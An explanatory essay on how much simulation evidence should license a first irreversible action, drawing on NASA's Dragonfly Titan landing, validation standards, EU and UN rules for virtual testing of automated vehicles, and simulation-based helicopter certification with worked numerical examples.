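# How much simulation evidence should license a first irreversible real-world action

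## What does it mean to license a first irreversible action on simulation?

A simulation imitates a real system or environment, on a computer or partly with real hardware, to predict what would happen in it. Engineers usually run simulations alongside real tests. But some actions can't be fully tested beforehand or undone afterwards, so the decision to go ahead depends largely on simulation. Car, aviation, space and robotics authorities each have their own rules for such decisions. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools that affect things outside the conversation.

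NASA's Dragonfly mission is a clear example. Dragonfly, a lander that flies on eight rotors, is due to launch in 2028 and land on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 2034. *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (Wright, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes its entry, descent and landing (EDL). A capsule enters the atmosphere at about 7.4 kilometres a second, slows under two parachutes for around two hours, and releases the lander some 900 metres above the ground. The lander falls freely for a moment, begins to fly, searches for a safe spot with a laser range-finder and cameras, and touches down. About 350 events have to happen before the release. Most of them follow a timed script without feedback, although the total descent time is uncertain by nearly 1,000 seconds. Safe mode, in which a spacecraft in trouble shuts down what it can and waits for instructions,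 stays off throughout. Waiting would not help, since a round-trip signal to Earth takes more than two hours.

NASA (2026) announced on 23 October that Dragonfly had completed its first simulated flight. Its first real flight on Titan will also be its landing. How much simulation evidence, and what other evidence, should NASA have before it releases the capsule? An action's evidentiary bar is the amount and kind of evidence it requires. Licensing the action means deciding that the evidence meets this bar, whether the person deciding is a regulator, a mission director or an engineer.

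### Verified but not valid

Verification checks whether a simulator correctly implements the model its makers intended. Validation checks how closely the simulator matches the real world for the use at hand. A simulator can pass verification perfectly and still fail validation badly. Both definitions follow NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which originated after the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

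Suppose a programmer wants to know how fast an object hits the ground on Titan after falling 900 metres, and uses the textbook law for a fall without air, v = √(2gh). With Titan's gravity at about 1.4 metres per second squared, the answer is 50 metres per second, after 36 seconds. The programmer's simulation computes the fall in one-millisecond steps and matches the formula to many decimal places, so it passes verification.

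But Titan has air, and near the surface that air is about four times as dense as Earth's, according to *Dragonfly Entry and Descent Flight Mechanics Modeling and Analysis*. A falling object stops accelerating when drag balances its weight, at a speed of √(2βg/ρ), where ρ is the air density and β is the ballistic coefficient, the object's mass divided by its effective drag area. If ρ is 4.9 kilograms per cubic metre and β is 110 kilograms per square metre, the figure Wright and colleagues give for Dragonfly's entry capsule, the object's speed levels off at about 8 metres per second and it takes nearly two minutes to land. The simulator overstates the impact speed by a factor of six. This difference between simulated and real performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

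Debugging will never find this error, because the code contains no bug. The handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) similarly warns that a numerical solution can converge as the time steps shrink and still not match reality, and only a comparison with measurements can show whether it does. The handbook also recommends verifying the simulator before making this comparison. An unverified simulator may match a measurement by luck, which gives engineers little reason to trust it in any other scenario.

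### Two claims that people run together

Evidence that a system succeeds in the simulator is much easier to get than evidence that the simulator predicts reality in the case at hand. *Dragonfly Mission Entry and Descent Modeling and Simulation Overview* (Pensado, Winski and colleagues, 2025) provides the first kind. It tests the robustness of the entry sequence with a Monte Carlo analysis, running the simulation many times with the uncertain quantities drawn at random. Such an analysis can show that a design tolerates the variation its engineers included, but not that they included everything that matters. For example, with release heights anywhere from 800 to 1,000 metres, the airless simulator returns impact speeds between 47 and 53 metres per second, a narrow range far from the true value of 8.

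The second claim needs real data because the airless simulator returns the same numbers whether or not Titan has an atmosphere. Running it more times cannot show whether there is one, but a measurement can. Agreement with a second, more detailed simulator helps only if somebody has checked that simulator. NASA accepts a higher-fidelity simulation for comparison only if it meets the same conditions itself, so the chain of checks has to end in measurements.

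A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The chance that the real landing succeeds has two parts:

P(success) = P(simulator right) × P(success if right) + P(simulator wrong) × P(success if wrong)

Suppose thousands of flawless simulated landings bring the chance of success, if the simulator is right, close to 1. Engineers put the chance that it is right in every respect that matters at 0.9, and the chance of a successful landing if it is wrong at 0.5. The overall chance of success is then about 0.95. Another million simulated successes would leave it there, because they affect only the chance of success if the simulator is right, which is already close to 1.

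Dragonfly's engineers do have some real data. The Huygens probe, which landed on Titan in 2005, is the only mission to have taken measurements during a descent there, as Robb, Pensado and colleagues (2026) note in *Huygens Probe Entry, Descent, and Landing Dynamics Assessment Using a Multi-Body Parachute*. Those measurements are valuable because the atmosphere is one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the simulation. In *Assessing Huygens Probe Entry, Descent, and Landing at Titan Simulation using Dragonfly*, Pensado, Robb and colleagues (2025) simulated the Huygens descent with Dragonfly's atmosphere model. They report in their slides that the simulation matched the overall trajectory well, but matched the probe's attitude, or how it tilted on its way down, less well because their parachute model was too simple.

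So engineers may have reason to trust a simulator for one output and not for another. The domain of validation is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared the simulator with real data and found the match good enough, and NASA allows each output to have its own. Use outside that range is extrapolation. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), the laboratory that manages Dragonfly, made more than 700 wind-tunnel runs to raise confidence in its models "before extrapolating to Titan conditions". "Extrapolating" is accurate because the runs provided a good deal of evidence about the rotors but no direct evidence about Titan.

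The simulator's domain of validation is easy to confuse with the range in which the system has to work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the maker of an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task) describes an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to function. A car may stay inside that domain while driving through weather for which nobody has checked the simulator.

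NASA grades validation from 0 to 4. The top grade requires a match with measurements on the real system, in its real operating environment, over its full range of operation. NASA's handbook gives the solar arrays of the International Space Station as an example. The model simplified the station's geometry and largely ignored light reflected from neighbouring hardware, yet its predictions agreed well with the currents measured in orbit. Engineers could make that comparison because the station was already flying, but nobody can have such data before a first landing. For level 3, the measurements can come from the real system in a representative environment, and for level 2, from a similar system. A first action has to rely on a mix of these. Validation is one of eleven factors that NASA scores in a credibility assessment, the structured judgement of whether to rely on a simulator's results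 for a particular decision. Other factors include the origin of the input data and the independence of the reviewers.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with an acceptable amount of time and resources. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the steps Dragonfly takes in the last hours before atmospheric entry vary widely in how reversible they are. About three hours before entry, the craft switches on its inertial sensors, which it could switch off again. At 38 minutes, it begins to turn and spin itself up, which it could reverse by using some propellant and time. At 16 minutes, explosive cutters sever the coolant lines to the cruise stage, the part that carried the craft from Earth. At 10 minutes, the cruise stage separates, and from then on both pieces follow their final paths into the atmosphere.

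Reversibility also depends on time. An effect that could in principle be reversed may become permanent before anyone notices the problem. If something goes wrong as Dragonfly enters Titan's atmosphere, the lander will have left its capsule before any command from Earth could reach it. It also matters who bears the loss. A crash on Titan would hurt NASA, its scientists and the taxpayers who fund them, but it would endanger no bystanders. A failure of an automated car can kill a passenger, or a pedestrian who never agreed to the trial. People may accept a risk to themselves on weak evidence, but they have less standing to accept one on behalf of strangers, so a loss of the same size calls for stronger evidence when it falls on others.

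An action is irreversible if it cannot be undone, whatever its size. Dragonfly will hibernate for long periods during its cruise to Saturn with nearly everything aboard switched off, but operators on Earth can wake it with a command. Severing a coolant line is a much smaller change, but it is permanent. The difference matters for evidence because people can often take a large reversible action in stages and check the simulator against real data from each one. Some irreversible actions also come with plenty of data. An explosive cutter destroys what it cuts every time, but engineers can fire a hundred of them on a bench and count the failures. The hard case is an irreversible, high-stakes action with no small version to try first.

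### Three senses of "first"

A first action is the first real instance of an action by a given system, with no earlier real trial to learn from. Dragonfly's landing on Titan is a first in this sense, even though Huygens landed there earlier. Huygens measured the air that Dragonfly has to cross, and those measurements carry over. But Huygens had no rotors, so it could not show whether a rotorcraft can start flying in that air.

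When other systems have done something similar, engineers have a reference class, a set of past cases close enough for their failure rate to inform the estimate. Mars landings are the obvious reference class here, but they are only a partial match because a craft spends about two minutes under parachutes on Mars and more than an hour and a half on Titan. The longer descent brings additional thermal, power and stability problems. Some components have closer precedents. Wright and colleagues report that the heatshield uses the same tile material as two earlier Mars missions, and that the capsule's rear shell is a scaled-up version of the one from NASA's Genesis mission.

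An action that is the first of its kind anywhere has no reference class as a whole. Dragonfly's release comes close to that, since no craft has yet landed on another world by flying on rotors straight out of its capsule. The case for such an action has to rest on physics, tests of the parts, and an argument that the parts will work together.

The third situation is a repeat under new conditions. After landing, Dragonfly will fly about once every 16 to 32 Earth days for more than three years, over ground it has not crossed before. By then its engineers will have real flight records from the same machine in the same air, and will mostly need to judge how far the next flight departs from them. They will still be extrapolating, but from much better evidence. After a run of successes, though, they can mistake a new condition for a familiar one.

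### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

All of this assumes that validation is possible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that it is impossible for natural systems. By verification they meant demonstrating that a model is true, a much stronger standard than NASA's check of an implementation. They accepted that the closed mathematics inside a program may be provable, but not that such a proof extends to the world. Natural systems are open, their inputs are never completely known, and every measurement carries its own assumptions. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel and make it look correct.

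Agreement with data does not prove that a model is true, because inferring truth from a successful prediction is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, an author promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home cannot conclude that it is raining. Modellers also commonly adjust a model until it fits the data. They cite a review of five models that researchers had later compared with events, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Data can confirm a model only by degrees, and confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful tests. They suspect that the same holds for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

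Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found ecological modellers divided between those who called validation essential and those who called it impossible. One way to resolve this is to ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than whether it is true. The airless simulator is again an example. It gives a speed of 1.40 metres per second one second after release, and a calculation with drag gives 1.39, so it works well for the first second of the fall even though it is useless for the impact. NASA likewise defines validation in terms of accuracy from the standpoint of the intended use. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists fitness for purpose as one of several ways to think about a model's quality.

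The reply works, but the difficulty is now in choosing the purpose and tolerance. Oreskes and colleagues had already noticed this problem in work on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, where researchers asked only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. As a partial safeguard, NASA advises engineers in its handbook to set the criteria for a good match before they see the comparison, so that the results cannot influence the criteria.

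Adequacy is also harder to judge when a model's builders and users are different people. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, makes that objection about data models in microbiome research. It plausibly extends to simulators, whose builders may never meet the official who authorises the landing. NASA's procedure has the builders list the permissible uses and the users compare their proposed use with that list.

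However, no procedure lets engineers observe the outcome of an action before it is taken. The only direct test of whether Dragonfly's simulator predicts its landing well enough is the landing itself. Until then, engineers can test the simulator against other cases, such as the Huygens descent or a model in a wind tunnel, but they have to argue that the differences do not matter.

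## What do vehicle regulators require before they accept a simulated test?

Car makers, unlike Dragonfly's engineers, can drive the real vehicle on a closed track, in conditions close to those it will meet later, and compare the results with the simulator's. But they can't stage every dangerous situation, because there are too many and some would injure people, so regulators accept simulated tests as part of the evidence. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer may sell it, a procedure called type approval. Part 4 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for automated driving systems (ADS), sets the conditions under which simulation may support that approval.

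### The European credibility assessment

Part 4 applies to the toolchain, the set of simulation tools that a manufacturer combines to test its ADS. The European Commission names five properties that make a toolchain credible:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
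- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ADS and the conditions in which the ADS has to work

To support these properties, the manufacturer documents how it manages its models, who works on them, what the toolchain is for, where the data came from, and how it carried out verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. It must also store every version of the toolchain that produced results for certification, and trace each result to its version. If a simulation has random elements, engineers must be able to reproduce any run exactly, so that an assessor can replay a particular crash.

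Not every tool needs the full treatment. A criticality assessment first considers how badly people could be hurt if the tool misled its users, and how much its results influence the ADS. Depending on the answers, the tool goes through the full credibility assessment, skips it, or falls into a middle group where the assessor decides. (The same two factors, consequence and influence, return in the later discussion of how the bar should move with the stakes.)

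A simple case helps with the technical steps. Suppose a simulator predicts how far an automated car travels before it stops for a pedestrian. If the car moves at speed v, its brakes take a time τ to respond, and it then slows at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 16.2 metres.

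The manufacturer starts with code verification, looking for logical and numerical flaws, for example by comparing the program's output with an exact solution such as this formula. It also has to search widely through combinations of inputs for any that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. In calculation verification, it then estimates the numerical error that remains even in a correct program. For example, if the simulator advances in steps of a hundredth of a second and treats the speed as constant within each step, it overstates the stopping distance by about 7 centimetres. The manufacturer has to keep such errors small enough not to affect validation.

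Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. Lengthening the brake delay by 10% adds 0.4 metres to the stopping distance, while cutting the deceleration by 10% adds 1.3 metres. The manufacturer should therefore take more care over the deceleration, which depends on the tyres and the road. Under Part 4, it must use sensitivity analysis to identify the most critical parameters and show that it calibrated them robustly. Calibration means adjusting a model until it agrees better with data.

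The European Commission describes verification as assurance that the simulation will not behave unrealistically for inputs that nobody can test. This overstates what verification shows, since the airless Titan simulator also passed it.

### Validation and safety margins

To validate the simulator, the manufacturer chooses which simulated results to compare with real ones, such as how often a camera detects a pedestrian, how the car's position and speed change over time, or when braking begins. It then chooses a statistical measure of how well the two agree, and scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions in which it will use the simulator.

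The manufacturer may validate parts of the toolchain, such as the sensor models or the vehicle's dynamics, the integrated system, or several of these. A good camera model and a good brake model can still fail together if, for example, the simulated camera passes on its detections faster than the real one. The integrated system may match real tests only because two errors inside it cancel, as Oreskes and colleagues warned. Checking both would be safer, but Part 4 lets the method depend on the toolchain's structure and purpose. It also does not expressly require the manufacturer to validate a model on different data from those used to calibrate it.

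The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No set of scenarios can guarantee this, because it requires extrapolation. A manufacturer can at most argue that the untested scenarios involve the same physics and the same kinds of road user as the tested ones.

The last step is to work out how uncertain the results are. The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in its input data, in the model's parameters and in the model's structure, for instance by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. It then calculates how these uncertainties affect the toolchain's results. If the car's real deceleration could be between 7 and 9 metres per second squared and its delay between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds, the stopping distance could be between 14.2 and 18.6 metres. The regulation requires "proper safety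 margins" that depend on this uncertainty. In this example, a cautious manufacturer would count a simulated stop of 16.2 metres as a success only if the car had at least 2.4 metres to spare.

Part 4 also asks manufacturers to try to separate variation that no research can remove, such as the state of the road on a given day, from ignorance that more measurements would reduce, such as not knowing a brake's exact delay.

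### Who sets the accuracy threshold?

Suppose real stops on a track average 16.9 metres, so the simulator's prediction is 4% too short. Part 4 gives no number for deciding whether that is close enough. Under "Accuracy requirement", the European Commission states only that the threshold "is defined during the M&S analysis" (M&S stands for modelling and simulation) and that validation must show that the chosen indicators are met. The manufacturer carries out that analysis and must justify its tolerance as acceptable for the purpose of the test, but the same simulator and car would pass with a 5% tolerance and fail with a 3% one.

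The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's documents. It may also run physical tests of the complete integrated tool, but does not have to. The regulation forbids the authority to substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on the competence of the simulation team.

The rules outside Part 4 contain a firmer safeguard. Approval may not rest on computer simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, as far as they fit the vehicle's operating conditions. In these tests the car must, among other things, avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres an hour, cope with other vehicles cutting in, and obey temporary signs at roadworks. These tests evaluate the car, so they reveal an error in the simulator only if somebody also runs the same scenarios in simulation and compares the results.

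The EU has also limited how many people a mistake could affect. Since 2022, it has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market but capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The 2026 regulation is a step towards lifting the cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. It leaves Part 4 unchanged, but for valet parking the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the car's safety tests, so regulators are evidently willing to set such criteria themselves when the task is narrow.

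### When a simulation replaces one physical test

Older vehicle rules use simulation for much narrower purposes. Annex VIII of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's general law on type approval, lets a manufacturer replace certain prescribed physical tests with virtual ones. The manufacturer has to validate its mathematical model by showing that the results are comparable to those of a physical test, and submit a validation report. If it changes the model in a way that could invalidate the report, the approval authority may require a new validation.

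UN Regulation No. 140 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. In the physical test, a driver or steering robot swerves the car sharply, and one second after the steering ends, the car's rate of turn must have fallen to 35% of its peak or less. Once one car has passed, the manufacturer may use simulation to show that other variants of the same type comply. This is a modest extrapolation from a real car to a similar one, and the manoeuvre and the quantity to measure are known in advance. Even so, the regulation sets no numerical limit on the simulator's error and requires only that its behaviour be comparable with practical tests.

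Euro NCAP, which rates crash safety but does not approve cars for sale, goes further. It has introduced virtual tests for far-side crashes, in which an impact on one side throws an occupant across the car. It compares the manufacturer's simulations with physical tests using ISO 18571, a standard that scores the agreement between two curves from 0 to 1. Numerical criteria for a simulator are therefore feasible, at least when the test is fixed and instruments record the same signals each time.

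Regulators are now trying to write common conditions for virtual tests across all UN vehicle rules. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises France's report on a workshop in May 2026. Most participants wanted to start from the latest text on automated driving systems (ADS) and to keep virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing. They had not agreed on safety margins, levels of credibility or the skills auditors need. After a later workshop, GlobalAutoRegs still listed margins and credibility levels among the open issues, with competing proposals from Britain and Europe and from the car makers.

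### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share a technical foundation but have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation (GTR), now No. 26, is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and each decides whether and how to use it.

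Under both drafts, the manufacturer has to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety management system, which governs how the company works, and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these documents and on monitoring after launch "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

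The GTR also sets credibility requirements for simulation. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This documentation is the automotive counterpart of NASA's list of permissible uses. It gives assessors specific grounds for objecting if, for example, a manufacturer lists heavy rain as a limitation but relies on simulated drives in heavy rain.

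An assessor may also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance, described by GlobalAutoRegs, under which these tests could themselves be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. They could cover situations inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the ADS. Virtual tests cost less and can cover many more scenarios. However, an assessor who uses the manufacturer's own simulator can detect a badly chosen set of scenarios but not errors in the simulator itself, such as a bad model of the brakes. In the same month SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed instead that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing and that the assessor can ask for evidence on additional scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

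Real driving after launch also tests the simulator. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must already notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, report several other kinds of problem within a month, and show every year that the ADS performs consistently with the assessment made before it went on sale. If the simulator overstated the vehicle's safety, these reports should eventually reveal it, but people may already have been injured.

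The legal status of the two texts differs as well. The forum established the GTR on 24 June by a consensus vote that included the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, as the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record. Countries that are party to the underlying agreement should now start their national procedures. One that finds it cannot adopt the text has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

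Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. A document explaining how to interpret both texts is also unfinished. The working party sent it to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

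### The objection that makers mark their own work

A manufacturer that builds the simulator, chooses the scenarios and sets the threshold could choose a threshold it already knows it can meet. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised a similar worry about safety cases in its comments to NHTSA. It supports their use but warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The danger is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports also wants NHTSA to explain how to measure equivalence to a careful human driver.

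The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, complains about the same gap. It objects that the rules on simulation credibility are extremely prescriptive about process, in some cases down to the qualifications of individual staff, yet set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The Alliance wants requirements scaled to risk, and it doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of real situations. Consumer Reports also wants clearer criteria, but it wants outsiders to check that they are met, while the Alliance would rather keep self-certification.

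The usual defence is that no single number could fit every model and use. Part 4 gives this reason for its general approach, citing the wide differences between driving systems and between kinds of simulation. The draft UN guidance applies the same reasoning to the human-driver standard. Under one proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and no single approach would count as better than another.

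The defence is correct but incomplete. In the braking example, the simulator's error of 0.7 metres is harmless if the simulated car stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian, but if it stops half a metre short, the real car could hit the pedestrian. A universal limit of 4% would be too strict for the first case and too lax for the second. Detection rate and time to collision would each need a different limit.

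But this is only an argument against using one number for everything. It is not a reason to let the manufacturer choose the number for each use, or to let it choose after seeing how well the simulator performs. An authority could agree on a threshold for each use before the comparison, which is close to what NASA advises its own engineers to do. That would require assessors with enough expertise to negotiate over sensor models, and the Alliance may be right that they are scarce, but it would still be a smaller task than building a second simulator.

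The rules are likely to change further. According to GlobalAutoRegs' document list, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The European Commission has listed testing and credibility issues for a second phase of work, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

### Real miles and the first driverless trip

California relies more on staged permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. In April 2025 the department proposed amendments that would require makers of light vehicles to drive 50,000 test miles at one stage before moving to the next, and makers of heavy trucks to drive 500,000.

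These miles are too few to show that a system kills fewer people than human drivers do, since American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. But they expose the system to situations that no engineer thought to include in the simulator, and they produce recordings that engineers can check the simulator against.

But a safety driver makes the record harder to interpret, because when the driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, uses simulation to estimate this. In 2020 it reported 47 collisions or other contacts over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, 29 of which happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the driver had not intervened. So even a collision count from real driving can depend on how well a simulator predicts the behaviour of other road users.

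Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, began hauling customers' freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Texas did not require a permit at the time, so Aurora made the decision itself, based on a safety case for that route. In it, Aurora claimed that the truck drives proficiently, handles its own faults safely and resists misuse, and that the company learns from problems and deserves trust. The supporting record was about three million miles driven with human supervision and more than 10,000 deliveries. Aurora had also reconstructed 29 fatal crashes on the same highway in simulation, and reported that its system would have avoided all of them.

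By then the software had driven the route many times, so the main difference on the first driverless trip was that nobody was in the cab to correct it. The real-world miles were direct evidence about ordinary driving. For the rare emergencies in which a supervisor might have prevented a crash, Aurora relied much more on simulation and track tests. The reconstructed crashes are limited evidence because they were all crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so they could not reveal mistakes that only an automated truck would make.

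Aurora could also reverse the decision, though it could not reverse the consequences of a crash. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle, although Aurora maintained that its system did not need an observer.

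## When may simulation replace a flight test?

Unlike Aurora, which decided for itself how much its simulations should count, an aircraft maker must satisfy an aviation authority, which certifies each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. The authority expects flight tests unless the maker offers something as good. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* allows a maker to show that an airliner meets the flight requirements through either tests on an aeroplane of that type or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". European rules for helicopters use the same words.

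The phrase sets two requirements. A calculation must start from test data, so even good theory alone does not qualify. It must also be as accurate as a test would have been. Engineers can check that accuracy only in conditions they have flown, and the untested conditions are often the most dangerous or expensive to test. This is the main difficulty for certification by analysis, which uses calculation and simulation in place of physical tests.

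### Structures: analysis backed by tests

The airframe strength rule, *§ 25.307*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, depends more on past experience. A manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must test the structure under load. The rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014).

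Most of the evidence is still analysis, because testing every critical combination of loads is impractical. The FAA therefore ties the amount of testing to the novelty of the structure. For a new kind of structure, makers normally test large parts or a nearly complete airframe to the highest load they expect in service and to the ultimate load, which is usually 1.5 times that load. A structure similar to one they have already tested may need only a few additional tests, and a nearly identical one may need none. For example, a change in the spacing of a wing's ribs may require more testing. If the aircraft only gets heavier, and the maker thickens some parts to match but keeps the same materials and layout, the original tests may be enough.

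Complex structures need computer models, such as finite element models, which divide a structure into many small connected pieces. The FAA considers these models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. If a wing survives the test but bends differently from the prediction, the FAA expects the maker to find out why, because the same model has to predict what happens under all the loads that nobody tested.

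The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants measurements of the loads themselves. Its *CS 25.301 Loads* describes using strain gauges, pressure sensors and accelerometers in flight, and recording the data engineers need to correlate their model with the flight tests.

In July 2020 EASA proposed fuller guidance in certification memorandum CM-S-014. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) explains that manufacturers increasingly rely on simulation, often while cutting physical testing, so the quality of the simulation needs more attention. The memorandum covers finite element and related methods for large aeroplane structures, including how to handle extrapolation and how much experience engineers need. It is not yet final and would not be binding even if it were. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, dated 17 December 2025, lists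 it under "CRD review", the stage at which the agency reviews public comments.

### How much the simulation counts, and how far it reaches

A European research project has worked out a more detailed scheme for helicopters, with EASA and the manufacturer Leonardo as partners. Padfield, van ‘t Hoff and colleagues, in *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis*, a book published in 2026, present it as guidance that might one day become a formally accepted way to show compliance. An applicant begins with a particular certification rule and asks how much the decision will depend on the simulation. There are four levels of influence:

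1. De-risking: pilots and engineers use the simulation to rehearse a flight test and look for hazards.
2. Critical point analysis: the simulation helps them choose which conditions to test in flight.
3. Partial credit: the simulation counts as proof for some of the conditions, or for one aspect of the rule.
4. Full credit: the simulation replaces the certification flight tests for that rule.

The applicant then asks how far the predictions go beyond the domain of validation. Suppose engineers have compared a simulator with flights at altitudes from 3,000 to 7,000 feet. The four levels of predictability are:

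1. Full interpolation: all the predictions are inside the domain, for example at 5,000 feet.
2. Limited extrapolation: most are inside, and a few go beyond it by no more than present guidance accepts. For a helicopter's controllability, the FAA usually allows up to 2,000 feet above the highest test site, or 9,000 feet here.
3. Extensive extrapolation: some go well beyond that, for example to 11,000 feet.
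4. Full extrapolation: every prediction is outside the domain. A landing after a total loss of power might be such a case, although engineers could still learn something from unpowered descents that the pilot ends at a safe height.

Simulation could replace a large share of certification flights. In one of the book's examples, 70% of the conditions that a rule covers lie inside the domain of validation. The applicant simulates 60% of those and all of the conditions outside the domain, which leaves only 28% of the conditions needing a certification flight. The applicant would still have to fly beforehand to validate the simulator, so total flying would fall by less than the 28% figure suggests.

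### Margin over uncertainty

The third part of the scheme is the confidence ratio,

CR = M/U

where M is the margin between the predicted performance and the limit in the rule, and U is the uncertainty of the prediction, in the same units. Suppose at least 10% of a control's travel must remain in reserve, and the simulator predicts 16%. The margin is 6 percentage points. If the uncertainty is 5 points, the confidence ratio is 1.2.

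A ratio below 1 means that the uncertainty is larger than the margin. The book suggests higher minimum ratios for simulations that count for more or reach further:

| Influence | Full interpolation | Limited extrapolation | Extensive extrapolation | Full extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-risking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Critical point analysis | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Partial credit | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
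| Full credit | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.2 would therefore be enough for full credit with limited extrapolation, but not with extensive or full extrapolation. To reach 1.4, the applicant would have to reduce the uncertainty below about 4.3 points (6/1.4 = 4.29) with the same margin, or increase the margin, for instance by accepting a lower maximum weight.

The uncertainty has three main sources: numerical error, imprecise input data and simplifications in the model itself. The book combines them as

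U = √(u_num² + u_inp² + u_model²)

If the numerical error is negligible, the inputs contribute 3 points and the model contributes 4, the total is 5, the root sum of squares. Cutting the model's contribution by about a quarter, to 3.1, would reduce the total to 4.3. Reaching the same total by improving only the inputs would require cutting their contribution by about half. Working on the largest source first is usually more effective.

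*Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) describes these thresholds as purely illustrative, with no rigorous theory behind them. The book keeps the numbers and the caveat, but renames the lowest band, from 1.0 to 1.1, from "low" to "minimum acceptable" confidence. It adds that an applicant might justifiably set its minimum at 1.05. Applicants and authorities would have to negotiate the actual figures for each rule.

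They would also have to agree on what U means. If it is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.2 leaves about a 12% chance that the true performance is below the limit. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio leaves less than a 1% chance. This choice changes the risk more than raising the ratio from 1.2 to 1.4. The table also has no column for the severity of a failure, which the EU's car rules consider at the outset. In the helicopter scheme, the parties can account for severity only through the ratio they agree on for each rule.

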